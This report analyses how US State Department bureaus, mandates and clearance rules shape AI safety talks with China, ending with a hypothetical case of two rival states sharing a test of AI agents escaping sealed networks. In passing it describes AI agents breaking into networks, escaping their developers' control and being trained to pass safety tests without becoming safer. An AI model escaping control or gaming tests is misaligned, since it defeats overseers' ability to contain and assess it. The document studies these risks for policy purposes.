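# Where foreign ministries place AI safety diplomacy, and how it affects talks with rivals

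## Foreign ministries, channels between rivals, and AI safety talks

In AI safety talks, governments discuss accidents involving advanced artificial intelligence, its misuse, or the loss of control over it. The United States and China held their first such talks in May 2024 and agreed two years later to resume them. Talks about trade in AI chips are separate, although the two governments often argue about chips, sometimes in the same week as they discuss safety.

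When a government seeks AI safety talks with a rival, its choice of which office runs them may affect who attends, what they can discuss and whether the next meeting takes place after a quarrel over tariffs, chips or Taiwan. The size of this effect is hard to establish because leaders tend to pick an office that suits the state of relations. If talks go well under a finance minister, the finance ministry may be well suited to running them, or the leaders may have already wanted the talks to go well and chosen a minister they trusted for that reason.

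### How a foreign ministry works

A foreign ministry runs a country's embassies and its daily dealings with other governments. The main divisions of most large ministries are bureaus, each with its own head, staff and budget. (China's ministry calls them departments.) A regional bureau handles relations with a group of countries, such as those of East Asia, and usually contains a "desk" of officers who follow one country. A functional bureau handles one subject, such as arms control or cyber policy, across all countries.

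Either the China desk or a functional bureau could handle AI talks with China. Officials on the China desk know their counterparts in Beijing and what else the two governments are currently arguing about. Officials in a functional bureau know the subject and have probably discussed it with many other governments, but they may not know that a presidential visit is six weeks away and that nobody wants a dispute before then.

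Each bureau has a mandate, a written statement of its purpose, which guides whom it hires, what its staff work on first and what its head can report as a success at the end of the year. A regional bureau responsible for keeping relations steady can report a calm meeting as a success, but a bureau responsible for countering a rival may not be able to. American mandates to counter rivals often use the phrase "strategic competition", Washington's term for long-term rivalry with China and other powers.

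Before diplomats can present a position in talks, other offices must approve it, a process called clearance. Suppose an officer drafts a proposal that each government should warn the other when an AI system escapes its developer's control. The draft goes to the ministry's lawyers and to other bureaus with a stake in it, then to the defence and commerce ministries and the intelligence agencies. Any of them can approve the draft, rewrite it or object. The defence ministry might strike out a phrase that would oblige it to disclose a military accident, and the commerce ministry might ask for a sentence stating that chip controls remain in place. If two offices cannot agree, the dispute goes to their superiors and, if it is serious enough, to the leader's own staff. The diplomat may present only the final text, and if the other side responds with a new idea, she will normally have to take it home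 and repeat the process.

The office that writes the first draft has an advantage because the others are editing its text. But any office that must clear a proposal can block it without attending a meeting. Moving the talks to another bureau changes who writes the draft but may not change who can block it. This is one reason to doubt that placement matters as much as it appears to on an organisation chart.

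Where a government places AI safety diplomacy also affects which office the other government chooses as its counterpart, because governments like to match delegations by rank and subject. If one country sends its finance minister, the other will probably not send an arms control specialist.

### Other homes for the talks

The leader's own security staff can settle arguments between ministries and speak with the leader's authority, but they are few, and in many countries they leave when the leader does. They can also share the work with ministries. According to the White House, a member of its security staff and a State Department envoy jointly led the American delegation to Geneva in 2024, and Commerce Department officials were part of it.

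A finance or trade ministry, which both governments chose in 2026, can offer things the rival wants, such as lower tariffs. That gives the rival a reason to attend, but it also makes it easier to bring tariffs into the bargaining. A technology ministry knows the companies but usually has no authority over the military or intelligence agencies. The armed forces can talk directly to their counterparts, as the American and Chinese militaries do about encounters at sea and in the air, but they are an odd choice for discussing a fault in a commercial chatbot.

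An independent agency, such as a regulator or a government institute that tests AI models, can send engineers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, similarly suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies might house the technical staff for a warning system. But engineers cannot commit a government. Xiao (2026) called this the "expertise-authority gap" in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Companies, universities and specialist groups hold much of the knowledge about advanced AI, while governments have the power to make policy and manage a crisis. None of these options for housing AI diplomacy closes the gap by itself.

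### What the talks might cover

Xiao, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, sorted the possible subjects under three headings from the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks. The first is misuse by people outside government, such as terrorists who use AI to attack computer networks or make biological weapons. Xiao thought this was the best place to begin, and suggested that the two sides identify types of critical infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable cyber activities. The second is malfunction, where they could compare how they test models, classify risks and report incidents. The third is AI's broad effect on society, including jobs, education and children. Xiao expected this to be the least politically sensitive subject, which is plausible, but it is also the furthest from the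 accidents and attacks that worry security officials.

American officials have described a narrower agenda. In a speech on 10 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to a summary in HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), wanted the talks to move on to what developers must do before they release a system. That would be a much bigger step, since exchanging testing practices doesn't require anyone to test.

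The most concrete item so far is an incident channel, a line for warning the other government about a serious AI incident, which the two countries agreed in September 2026 to set up. Triolo pointed out that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents to it. The two sides would then have to agree how bad an incident must be before one notifies the other. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks on its own, gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, expected the governments to set the bar at serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Many break-ins by AI agents would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's.

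Warnings about AI accidents need to be fast because an accident can look like an attack. A government whose power grid has just failed may have little time to work out whether a rival's AI system malfunctioned or was used deliberately, and Xiao fears that it could retaliate for an accident. A prompt warning could help, but only if the receiving government believes it.

### Why each side suspects the other

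R. David Edelman, a former American official who has spent seven years in unofficial US-China discussions of AI, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that those discussions rest on mutual interest rather than mutual trust.

Some of the distrust comes from the subject itself. To discuss a risk usefully, officials have to describe what their systems can do and where the safeguards fail, which is exactly what a rival's intelligence service wants to know. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials were defending the talks because they would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a sensible argument to make to sceptics in Washington, but it gives Chinese officials who read it a good reason to say less. The incident channel has the same problem, because warning a rival about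 an accident also reveals a weakness. Triolo thought the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

The other worry is that a promise to test for longer or release later affects the leader in a race differently from the follower, and each side can suspect that the other has calculated who would benefit. According to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*, American officials and companies accuse Chinese firms of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers to copy its abilities. Someone who accepts that charge may think any slowdown would give China time to catch up. Chinese officials have the opposite suspicion. When leaders of American technology companies called for slower AI development on safety grounds, China's Foreign Ministry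 dismissed the idea as "fear-mongering".

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought that the United States was ahead but that China was close enough to believe it could catch up, so neither had much wish to slow down. He expected little from the talks while that remains true, but still thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks.

### Separate and absorbed

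A channel is a recurring, authorised line of communication between named offices of two governments. One meeting does not make a channel, and neither do unofficial meetings of scholars and former officials like Edelman's. A separate channel has its own agenda, officials and calendar, and it continues when other parts of the relationship go wrong. Talks are absorbed when the wider rivalry sets their agenda, timing or survival. An outsider can check for the difference with four tests:

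- Agenda: do the two sides keep to a list of AI risks, or do chips, tariffs and Taiwan get onto it?
- Officials: do the people who lead the talks have AI safety as their main job, or do they also run the quarrels?
- Calendar: do the meetings have dates of their own, or do they wait for a summit or a round of trade talks?
- Persistence: when another dispute breaks out, does the next meeting still happen?

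The evidence for these is uneven. Outsiders learn about the agenda largely from what participants choose to tell them, often in a readout, a government's published summary of a meeting. Delegation lists are better evidence, and they can be awkward. When Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio sat beside President Donald Trump at his meeting with President Xi Jinping in November 2026, their departments had just helped draft new restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. A calendar is easier to check. The two militaries met in Shanghai that week to discuss safety at sea and in the air, and Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026) reported that they settled the agenda for their 2027 working group there.

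Persistence is the hardest to judge, because nobody can observe it until something goes wrong. After the November meeting, Bessent said competition over AI would not affect what the two presidents had agreed about its military use. His forecast may be right, but it comes from a participant.

An invented case shows how a channel can pass some of these tests and fail others. Two rivals, Halvia and Torrin, agree to talk about AI agents that break into hospital computers. They list four technical items and a year later are still discussing only those, so the channel has its own agenda. It does not have its own officials. Halvia sends engineers from its hospital regulator, but they are led by a deputy trade minister who spends the rest of the month arguing about steel tariffs with the same Torrin official he meets in the hospital talks. The channel does have its own calendar, because the two governments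 have agreed in writing to meet every March and October.

Then in September Halvia's coastguard seizes a Torrin freighter. Torrin calls off the steel talks and the deputy minister stays home, and none of the engineers has the authority to lead the October meeting without him. Halvia offers a date in November. Torrin replies that it will come when it gets its ship back. This is linkage, which means making progress on one subject, or continued talks about it, depend on another subject. The channel has now failed on persistence as well, although it still has an agenda and a calendar.

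Suppose instead that the regulator's chief engineer had led the delegation and the October meeting had gone ahead. The engineer's role might have been the reason, or Torrin's president might simply have wanted to keep one channel open that autumn. Outside observers could not tell which without comparing cases, such as the same channel during several quarrels, or two channels run by different institutions during the same quarrel.

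### The US-China talks in outline

In 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue, which American officials call the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". China calls it an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

- Woodside, California, November 2023: President Joe Biden and Xi note the need to address the risks of advanced AI.
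- Geneva, 14 May 2024: American and Chinese officials hold the first government talks on those risks.
- Lima, 16 November 2024: Biden and Xi affirm that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- Beijing, 13–15 May 2026: Trump and Xi agree to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.
- New York, 20 September 2026: Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng discuss AI during trade talks, and Bessent says the United States has proposed a notification mechanism.
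- Washington, 24–25 September 2026: Trump and Xi establish the dialogue and agree to create an incident channel, with the next exchange due in November, according to both governments' statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).
- Shenzhen, 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi agree, by Bessent's account, that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, though VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement after the meeting included this.

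## Which State Department offices have held AI, and what they were told to do

Seth Center, then the acting special envoy for technology, led the State Department's delegation when American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, he recalled in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026). The envoy reported directly to the Secretary of State. Two years later, the department had a new bureau for countering adversaries' use of AI and a coalition for protecting AI supply chains, but the Treasury Department led the talks with Beijing.

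Several of the changes in between were to reporting lines. The Under Secretaries rank below the Secretary and Deputy Secretary, and each is responsible for a group of bureaus in a field such as economics or international security. An Assistant Secretary usually heads a bureau. An official who reports straight to the Secretary has fewer people to persuade than one who reports to an Under Secretary. A bureau also works most closely with the other bureaus under its Under Secretary, and competes with them for money.

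### The cyber bureau

The department set up its first office for cyber diplomacy in 2011, under a Coordinator for Cyber Issues in the Secretary's office. By 2019 members of Congress and the department both wanted a bigger office but disagreed about what it should cover. That January, members of Congress introduced a bill to put cyber security, the digital economy and internet freedom under one office. In June the department said it would create a bureau with a much narrower remit, covering cyber security and the security side of emerging technologies. This history comes from *Cyber Diplomacy* (Love-Grayer, 2025), testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

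Under the department's plan, an ambassador-at-large would have run the bureau and reported to the Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security. The Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, put the planned budget at $20.8 million and the staff at 80. The staff would have come from the cyber coordinator's office and an office in the arms control bureau that dealt with emerging security challenges.

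The GAO criticised the plan twice. In September 2020 it reported that the department had neither informed nor involved the other agencies that work on cyber diplomacy, which increased the risk of duplicated work. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo approved the bureau anyway on 7 January 2021, less than two weeks before the administration left office. Three weeks later the GAO reported that the department had not shown that it used data or evidence to design the bureau. Without evidence, the GAO said, the department could not be confident of setting the right priorities or giving the bureau suitable resources. The GAO objected to how the department had planned the bureau, but did not oppose a security mandate as such.

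The bureau's mandate combined competition with conflict prevention. The State Department's *Secretary Pompeo Approves New Cyberspace Security and Emerging Technologies Bureau* (2021) said the bureau's diplomacy would help protect computer networks and important technologies. The bureau's other aims were "reducing the likelihood of cyber conflict, and prevailing in strategic cyber competition". A government can try to make cyber conflict less likely by strengthening its own defences, but at some point it will probably want to talk to the governments it might end up fighting. The bureau would therefore have had a reason to talk with Moscow and Beijing, but the announcement did not instruct it to do so and mentioned engagement only with partners and allies.

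The Biden administration started again, and in May and June 2021 State Department officials consulted the defence, commerce and homeland security departments and the White House. They also reviewed which skills their own department lacked. In April 2022 they opened the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy, with a scope close to what the 2019 bill had proposed. It had policy units for international cyberspace security, communications networks and digital freedom, and its mission covered "national security challenges, economic opportunities, and implications to U.S. values". A Senate-confirmed ambassador-at-large led the bureau and reported to the Deputy Secretary rather than to the security or economic Under Secretary. The bureau had 108 positions and about $24 million in each of the 2023 and 2024 fiscal years.

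This bureau's duties did include talking to other governments. Its cyberspace security unit led diplomatic engagement in bilateral, regional and multilateral forums, a description that doesn't exclude rivals. But the bilateral dialogues Love-Grayer described were with "partner nations", and the examples in GAO's *Cyber Diplomacy* (2024) include Denmark and Ukraine. American diplomats met Russian and Chinese diplomats in United Nations working groups on cyberspace, where the subjects included peacetime norms and confidence-building measures, which are practical steps to make governments less likely to misread each other.

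The GAO concluded that the new structure had better positioned the department to pursue its cyber goals, partly because an ambassador could meet more senior foreign officials. This is one of the few official assessments of the effects of moving a subject within the department. It supports the idea that higher rank improves access, but much of the evidence came from department officials describing their own reform.

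### The special envoy for technology

In January 2023 the department created the Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology, which reported directly to the Secretary. The office led strategy on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology and coordinated other bureaus' work on them. Officials from the cyber bureau told the GAO that its work overlapped with the office's where AI policy involved wider questions of internet governance.

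The State Department's *Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology* says the office's mission was to ensure that the United States had an international strategy that "furthers its competitive advantages" in important technologies. In its announcement of the office, republished by U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, the department said that competition over these technologies was intensifying and told the office to engage "foreign partners".

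Someone reading the office's official description in 2023 would not have guessed that the office would help lead the first US-China talks on AI risks. Center explained that the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue and that the American side "took the mandate seriously", meaning the presidents' instruction. An office can therefore be given work not mentioned in its founding purpose, which limits how much anyone can predict from an official description.

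The arms control bureau also covered AI, along with space and cyber, according to *Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability*, a profile by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks. The bureau ran the National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which maintained secure communications with other governments to prevent misunderstandings that could lead to conflict. The center was probably the closest thing the department then had to the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to create in 2026.

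### The 2025 reorganisation

Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a reorganisation of the department in spring 2025 and carried out much of it in July. The important changes for AI were in the bureaus that report to the Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign policy research organisation, Rubio wanted to merge the arms control and nonproliferation bureaus, create a Bureau of Emerging Threats, and bring in bureaus from elsewhere in the department. Carnegie thought the changes could give the Under Secretary more influence but said important questions remained about money and staff.

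Current and former officials in the Arms Control Association's *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices* were more pessimistic, expecting the merger to reduce the government's capacity to deal with arms control and nonproliferation. Both judgements could be right, since an Under Secretary with a larger portfolio may have more influence in meetings but fewer specialists to send to them.

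Thomas DiNanno, the Under Secretary, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 24 March 2026 that he now had five bureaus instead of three (DiNanno 2026, *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*). They covered arms control and nonproliferation, emerging threats, counterterrorism, narcotics and law enforcement, and political-military affairs. He gave their combined annual budget as $9.1 billion, but almost all of that was foreign assistance, so the figure does not show how many people were available for diplomacy on AI.

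The reorganisation kept the cyber bureau. DiNanno said that Emerging Threats led the department's efforts against national security threats in cyberspace "alongside the Cyber and Digital Policy Bureau", which was not among the five bureaus he oversaw. Security Today's *State Department Launches Bureau of Emerging Threats* (2026) reported that setting up the new bureau involved restructuring the cyber bureau. In Inside Cybersecurity's *Ex-cyber diplomat* (2026), a former cyber diplomat warned that the new bureau might conflict with the existing structure.

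The new bureau has an Office of Cybersecurity, and the older bureau opened in 2022 with a unit for international cyberspace security. If a Chinese diplomat wanted to discuss an AI agent that had broken into a hospital network, either bureau could reasonably claim responsibility for the conversation, and the diplomat might have to wait while they decided which would handle it.

It is less clear what happened to the special envoy. DiNanno did not mention an envoy when he explained who dealt with AI threats, and the department's page about the office survives in a web archive. This suggests that the office closed or lost its role, though neither fact proves it. The two main AI efforts that the department began after the reorganisation, Emerging Threats and the supply chain coalition, both come under an Under Secretary, whereas in 2023 the lead office for AI strategy answered to the Secretary.

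### The Bureau of Emerging Threats

The department formally notified Congress of the new bureau on 20 March 2026 and announced it the following Monday. Computer Weekly noted that until then officials had said very little about what the bureau would do. The launch announcements gave no figures for its staff or budget.

ABC News' *State Department launches effort to counter cyberattacks, AI risks from Iran, others* reports that officials named Iran, China, Russia, North Korea and foreign terrorist organisations as adversaries. Iran unsurprisingly got the most attention, since the United States and Israel had begun military action against it the month before and American investigators were looking into a cyberattack on the medical technology company Stryker that they attributed to pro-Iranian hackers. China is one of several targets for the bureau, and was probably not the most urgent in the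 bureau's first weeks.

The bureau has five offices:

- Office of Cybersecurity
- Office of Critical Infrastructure Security
- Office of Disruptive Technology
- Office of Space Security
- Office of Threat Assessment

AI seems to belong mainly to the Office of Disruptive Technology, since Tommy Pigott, the department's principal deputy spokesperson, gave AI and quantum computing as examples of disruptive technology. But an AI system that attacked a power grid would also concern several of the other offices.

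Anny Vu, a career diplomat, leads the bureau. JNS's *US State Department launches Bureau of Emerging Threats* noted that she had recently been chargé d'affaires in Beijing, running the embassy in the absence of an ambassador. Vu told ABC News that her team would use "foreign policy and all tools of national power" to protect American interests. The department may have chosen her because her experience in Beijing would help her talk to Chinese officials, or because it wanted someone who understood a leading adversary.

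DiNanno's testimony is the fullest official statement of the bureau's purpose. He said the department had failed to anticipate how adversaries could turn new technologies into weapons, and that the bureau existed to correct this. It would use diplomacy and other agencies' resources "to counter adversary use of new technologies", including malicious uses of AI. He described its scope as "unbounded in terms of domain", from the sea floor to outer space.

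He was more specific about AI, saying the bureau leads the department's work on AI threats to national security. That work includes promoting American AI security as "the international gold standard", which presumably means persuading other governments to adopt American practices for protecting AI systems. It also includes "imposing costs on adversaries who engage in malicious behavior with AI systems". Governments usually do this through sanctions, visa bans and public accusations.

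This mandate covers misuse, at least when an adversary is responsible, but AI safety talks also deal with accidents and loss of control over AI systems, which are much harder to fit under it. If an American company's AI agent escaped its developer's control and damaged a Chinese network, there would be no adversary to punish and no malicious act to deter. The US government would need someone to call Beijing and explain, and DiNanno did not assign that job to the bureau.

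To illustrate the bureau's work on space security, DiNanno cited a recent American inspection of China's Zhongshan research station in Antarctica, the first since 2012, to check that China was complying with the Antarctic Treaty. He presented the visit as part of an effort to counter China's use of space infrastructure elsewhere. But in this case, a bureau with a mandate to counter China worked within a treaty that China had joined, under inspection rules that both countries had accepted and that require Chinese staff to let the inspectors in.

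### Does the bureau have a duty to talk with rivals?

Nothing in DiNanno's description gives Emerging Threats a duty to talk with rivals about AI. He did assign talks with other nuclear powers to another of his bureaus, Arms Control and Nonproliferation. He said its job was to lead diplomacy to "reduce unintentional escalation" and to pursue a better nuclear agreement through "strategic stability dialogues", which are talks between governments about how to avoid a nuclear crisis or an arms race.

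An AI incident channel is also meant to reduce the risk of unintentional escalation, so the arms control bureau could make a good case for handling AI accidents if the department ever took charge of the talks. DiNanno did mention AI in connection with that bureau, but he was referring to President Donald Trump's wish for an AI system that would help verify compliance with the treaty banning biological weapons.

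A bill before Congress would give the new bureau a basis in law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 5247* (2025), introduced by Representative Self on 10 September 2025, would require the Secretary to establish a Bureau of Emerging Threats and would authorise an Assistant Secretary to run it. In the version he introduced, the Assistant Secretary would have these main duties:

- advise the Secretary on emerging security threats, including lethal autonomous systems, engineered bioweapons and new uses of AI
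- mitigate threats from military applications of AI, biotechnology and quantum science
- lead engagement on diplomatic policy for national security activities and emerging threats in the polar regions, outer space and under the sea
- lead engagement on diplomatic policy for quantum information science

The bill lists AI under advising and mitigating, but not under engagement. The "engagement" it calls for is on the development of policy in coordination with other American agencies, which may not involve meeting foreigners and could largely mean meetings in Washington.

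The bill's section on the Bureau of Emerging Threats does not mention talks with rivals, but this is weak evidence that the bureau would be kept out of them. The section on the arms control bureau does not mention them either, and arms control officials do negotiate with rivals. The bill would also make the Under Secretary responsible for leading "bilateral and multilateral engagements" across his portfolio, which includes emerging threats, and he could assign the Assistant Secretary further duties. If the bill became law in that form, the Bureau of Emerging Threats could talk with Chinese officials about AI whenever its superiors told it to. DiNanno's testimony is better evidence of what those superiors intended, because he described both bureaus on the same occasion and gave the dialogues to only one of them.

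The bill has not settled the question. A committee voted 28 to 19 to send an amended version to the full House, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 5247 (119th) Bill Overview*.

The published mandate is narrower than that of the bureau Pompeo approved in 2021, which was supposed to compete with rivals and also make conflict with them less likely. DiNanno described Emerging Threats as still responsible for competition, and now for punishment too, but left the wider work of avoiding escalation to the arms control bureau.

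### The economic side and Pax Silica

The department's most visible work on AI in 2026 came from its economic officials. Jacob Helberg, the Under Secretary for Economic Affairs, runs Pax Silica, a coalition of governments that want to secure the minerals, chips and other components needed for AI. IBTimes UK's *US‑Led Pax Silica Push Might Isolate China* reports that Pax Silica is officially described as the department's "flagship effort on AI and supply chain security".

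Helberg and representatives of Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed the founding declaration of Pax Silica on 12 December 2025, according to the Hudson Institute (2026), a Washington research organisation. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates soon joined. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan in the group after a second summit in June 2026. Alongside that summit, 35 economies signed a related statement on AI opportunities. Bean reported complaints that the coalition was unfocused, placed no binding obligations on its members and left out Canada and Mexico, but thought it the best-placed group of its kind.

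Officials have given different impressions of how far Pax Silica is aimed at China. At its launch, the department said the initiative was meant to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers who could exploit it to apply pressure, and was not intended to isolate any one country. Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative* reported that Helberg also defended the sale of some advanced Nvidia chips to China. His defense of the sales suggests that cutting China off is not the initiative's only aim.

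By August 2026, the department had prepared a letter telling the 35 signatories of the June statement that they had to choose between the American coalition and China's rival framework, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026). China had launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July. Its membership had grown from 29 countries to 37 by November, according to *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. At least one country, Kazakhstan, had joined both groups.

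The United States and nine partners took the coalition's next step on 15 November 2026, when they signed the San Francisco Declaration. The timing was awkward for talks with Beijing, because Trump was due to meet President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen four days later. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technologies and to protect the ports, power supplies and computer networks on which AI supply chains depend. They also proposed five working groups, including one on "SI security and resilience", according to the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026).

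*State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reported that an internal cable had extended "super intelligence" (SI), Trump's preferred term for AI, to the department's emails, speeches, websites and official titles. The cable exempted legal language and historical records, so official titles and the laws that govern the department can use different names for the same subject.

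When reporters asked whether the declaration might affect the Shenzhen meeting, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning criticised "closed, exclusive groupings" in general terms but said the two governments were still in contact about the leaders' plans. The meeting went ahead. This is some evidence that Washington can build a coalition against dependence on China and discuss AI with China in the same week, but it is weak because both presidents had wanted to meet. Talks between less senior officials might be easier to cancel.

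Australia is a slightly better test. Days after signing the declaration, its government agreed to a dialogue with China on AI safety and governance, according to The Standard. Membership of Pax Silica evidently did not prevent that. But Australia isn't racing China to build the most advanced models, so its officials have less to hide and Beijing has less reason to suspect their motives.

Helberg has said little in public about the danger of AI accidents. At the June summit he told reporters that his government saw danger "through the prism of threats to our critical infrastructure and cyber security" (The National, *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives*, 2026). This view resembles DiNanno's concern with malicious uses, although the two men work in different parts of the department. It also overlaps with the misuse of AI against infrastructure, which Xiao, the Tsinghua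 researcher, thought was the easiest subject for US-China talks. Officials who see AI risk mainly as a threat to power grids could still have something to discuss with Beijing, if each side accepted that the other could also be a victim.

Congress may make the division between security and economics more permanent. H.R. 5248, which the House took up on 8 June 2026, would make an Under Secretary for economic growth, energy and the environment responsible for "developing international policies around new and emerging technologies" (Congressional Record, 2026). If both bills passed, the security Under Secretary would handle military and malicious uses of AI, while the economic one would handle technology policy more generally. Standards for testing AI models before release could fall to the economic side, where the bill's stated aim is standards that help the American economy grow. Accidents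 with security consequences would not clearly belong to either official.

### The China desk

The China desk belongs to the Bureau of East Asian and Pacific Affairs, which reports to the Under Secretary for Political Affairs. The desk has no AI mandate comparable to those of the functional offices. A third House bill, *H.R. 5246* (2025), has sections on the bureau and its Assistant Secretary, and one on notifying Congress of changes to the territory regional bureaus cover.

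The desk may still have had some influence. Its officers would normally expect to clear American positions on China, and they could have advised Center's delegation in Geneva without appearing on a public list. A regional office can also contribute people, as when Vu moved from the Beijing embassy to Emerging Threats and brought experience of China into a functional bureau.

| Office and date | Reporting line | Stated purpose | Publicly recorded role in AI talks with China |
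|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Security and Emerging Technologies bureau, approved January 2021; 80 staff planned | Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security | Secure critical technologies, make cyber conflict less likely and win "strategic cyber competition" | None; the department replaced the plan in 2022 |
| Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy, April 2022; 108 positions | Deputy Secretary, as of April 2025 | Address security, economic opportunities and American values in digital policy | None named |
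| Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology, January 2023 | Secretary of State | Further American "competitive advantages" | Acting envoy led the department's delegation in Geneva, 2024 |
| Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation, July 2025 | Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security | Prevent the spread of weapons, reduce unintentional escalation and hold strategic stability dialogues | None named |
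| Bureau of Emerging Threats, launched March 2026 | Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security | "Counter adversary use of new technologies" | None named |
| Pax Silica, December 2025 | Under Secretary for Economic Affairs | Secure AI supply chains with partner countries | None; a separate coalition without China |
| China desk, Bureau of East Asian and Pacific Affairs | Under Secretary for Political Affairs, through the bureau | Manage relations with China | None named |

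## How a bureau's mandate can change talks with a rival

If a Secretary of State assigned AI safety talks with China to the Bureau of Emerging Threats, its staff would take on a job its published mandate does not describe. According to the argument that placement matters, the mandate would still affect the talks. It would already have shaped whom the bureau hired and what its head counts as a good result, and these would shape the American negotiator's position. Chinese officials would also draw conclusions from the choice of bureau.

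### From the mandate to the meeting

A bureau's mandate first affects whom it hires. A bureau that must counter adversaries needs people who have worked on sanctions, intelligence or weapons programmes, while one that must reduce the risk of conflict needs people who have negotiated agreements or run hotlines. When a proposal arrives from Beijing, a former sanctions officer will probably look for what China gains by it, and a former hotline officer for what could go wrong without it. Both are sensible, but a busy officer may have time for only one.

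Officials who serve the same government can clash, even when each is doing their job, if they measure success differently. In October 2000, Al Qaeda militants bombed the USS Cole, an American destroyer, off the Yemeni port of Aden. Malis (2021), in *Conflict, Cooperation, and Delegated Diplomacy*, described the argument that followed between John O'Neill, who led the FBI's investigation, and Barbara Bodine, the US ambassador to Yemen. Bodine asked O'Neill to consider the delicate diplomatic setting, and he replied that he was there to investigate a crime. She wanted fewer agents with smaller weapons, and she eventually used her authority as ambassador to keep him out of the country.

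Bodine had a veto, and a bureau's mandate can influence who gets one in AI talks. A lead bureau that describes the talks as a technical exchange about accidents may be able to limit how many offices must approve a proposal. But if it describes them as part of a contest with an adversary, the offices that handle sanctions and counterintelligence can reasonably ask to see every draft.

The mandate also affects how hard the lead bureau fights those offices. Malis argued that diplomats posted abroad will devote more time, favours and political capital than other officials to good relations with their host country. An official whose success depends on reaching an agreement might contest a commerce ministry objection all the way up to the Secretary, while one whose success depends on conceding nothing might quickly accept it.

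Material that passes clearance goes into the negotiator's brief, which contains the approved positions, any fallback offers and some background on the other side. Staff tend to fill the brief with what they know. A negotiator with twenty pages on Chinese military laboratories and one paragraph on who in Beijing can approve an agreement will be good at spotting a trap, but she may spend the afternoon pressing someone who can't approve one.

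Officials on the other side will judge from the choice of office what a government wants and how much authority its diplomats have, and an office that reassures them about one may worry them about the other. A bureau with "threats" in its name could make Beijing suspect that Washington mainly wants intelligence, and Beijing might respond by sending security officials with orders to say little. But a friendly office with no influence at home is not much use to Beijing either, because, as Malis pointed out, a diplomat's promises are credible only if she can act on them herself or persuade her superiors to.

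### A hypothetical proposal in two bureaus

In this hypothetical case, Halvia, the country that seized its rival Torrin's freighter, has developed a test of whether an AI agent will try to copy itself out of a sealed computer network. Halvia's scientists want to share the test because an agent that escaped from a laboratory in Torrin could reach Halvia's hospitals within hours. The test consists of a written description, forty tasks that give the agent a chance to escape, and a scoring guide with examples of how Halvia's own models got out.

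Suppose the proposal goes to Halvia's Bureau for Countering Adversaries. The officer who drafts it used to track smuggled chips. She sees that Torrin's companies could train their models to pass the forty tasks without making them safer, and that the scoring guide would show Torrin's intelligence service where Halvia's safeguards are weak. She removes the tasks and the guide before anyone asks. Halvia's intelligence agency then adds a condition that Torrin first hand over its own records of escapes.

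Halvia's negotiator brings a two-page description containing nothing new to Torrin's scientists and demands Torrin's secrets, which Torrin refuses to share. The bureau's annual report records that Halvia protected its methods and exposed Torrin's reluctance to share. Under the bureau's mandate, both results count as successes.

Now suppose the proposal goes to the Bureau for Risk Reduction, where the drafting officer used to run a naval hotline. He wants to send everything, because Torrin's engineers cannot repeat the test without the tasks. The intelligence agency strikes out the scoring guide, and the commerce ministry objects to releasing the tasks. He gives up the guide but takes the dispute over the tasks to his superiors. After three weeks, his superiors agree to release ten tasks and keep thirty secret, so that Halvia can still check a model that has been trained on the ten. He warns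 in his brief that Torrin's science ministry needs the army's consent to discuss escapes, so the negotiator does not ask for records at the first meeting. A month later, Torrin's engineers report that two of their agents tried to escape.

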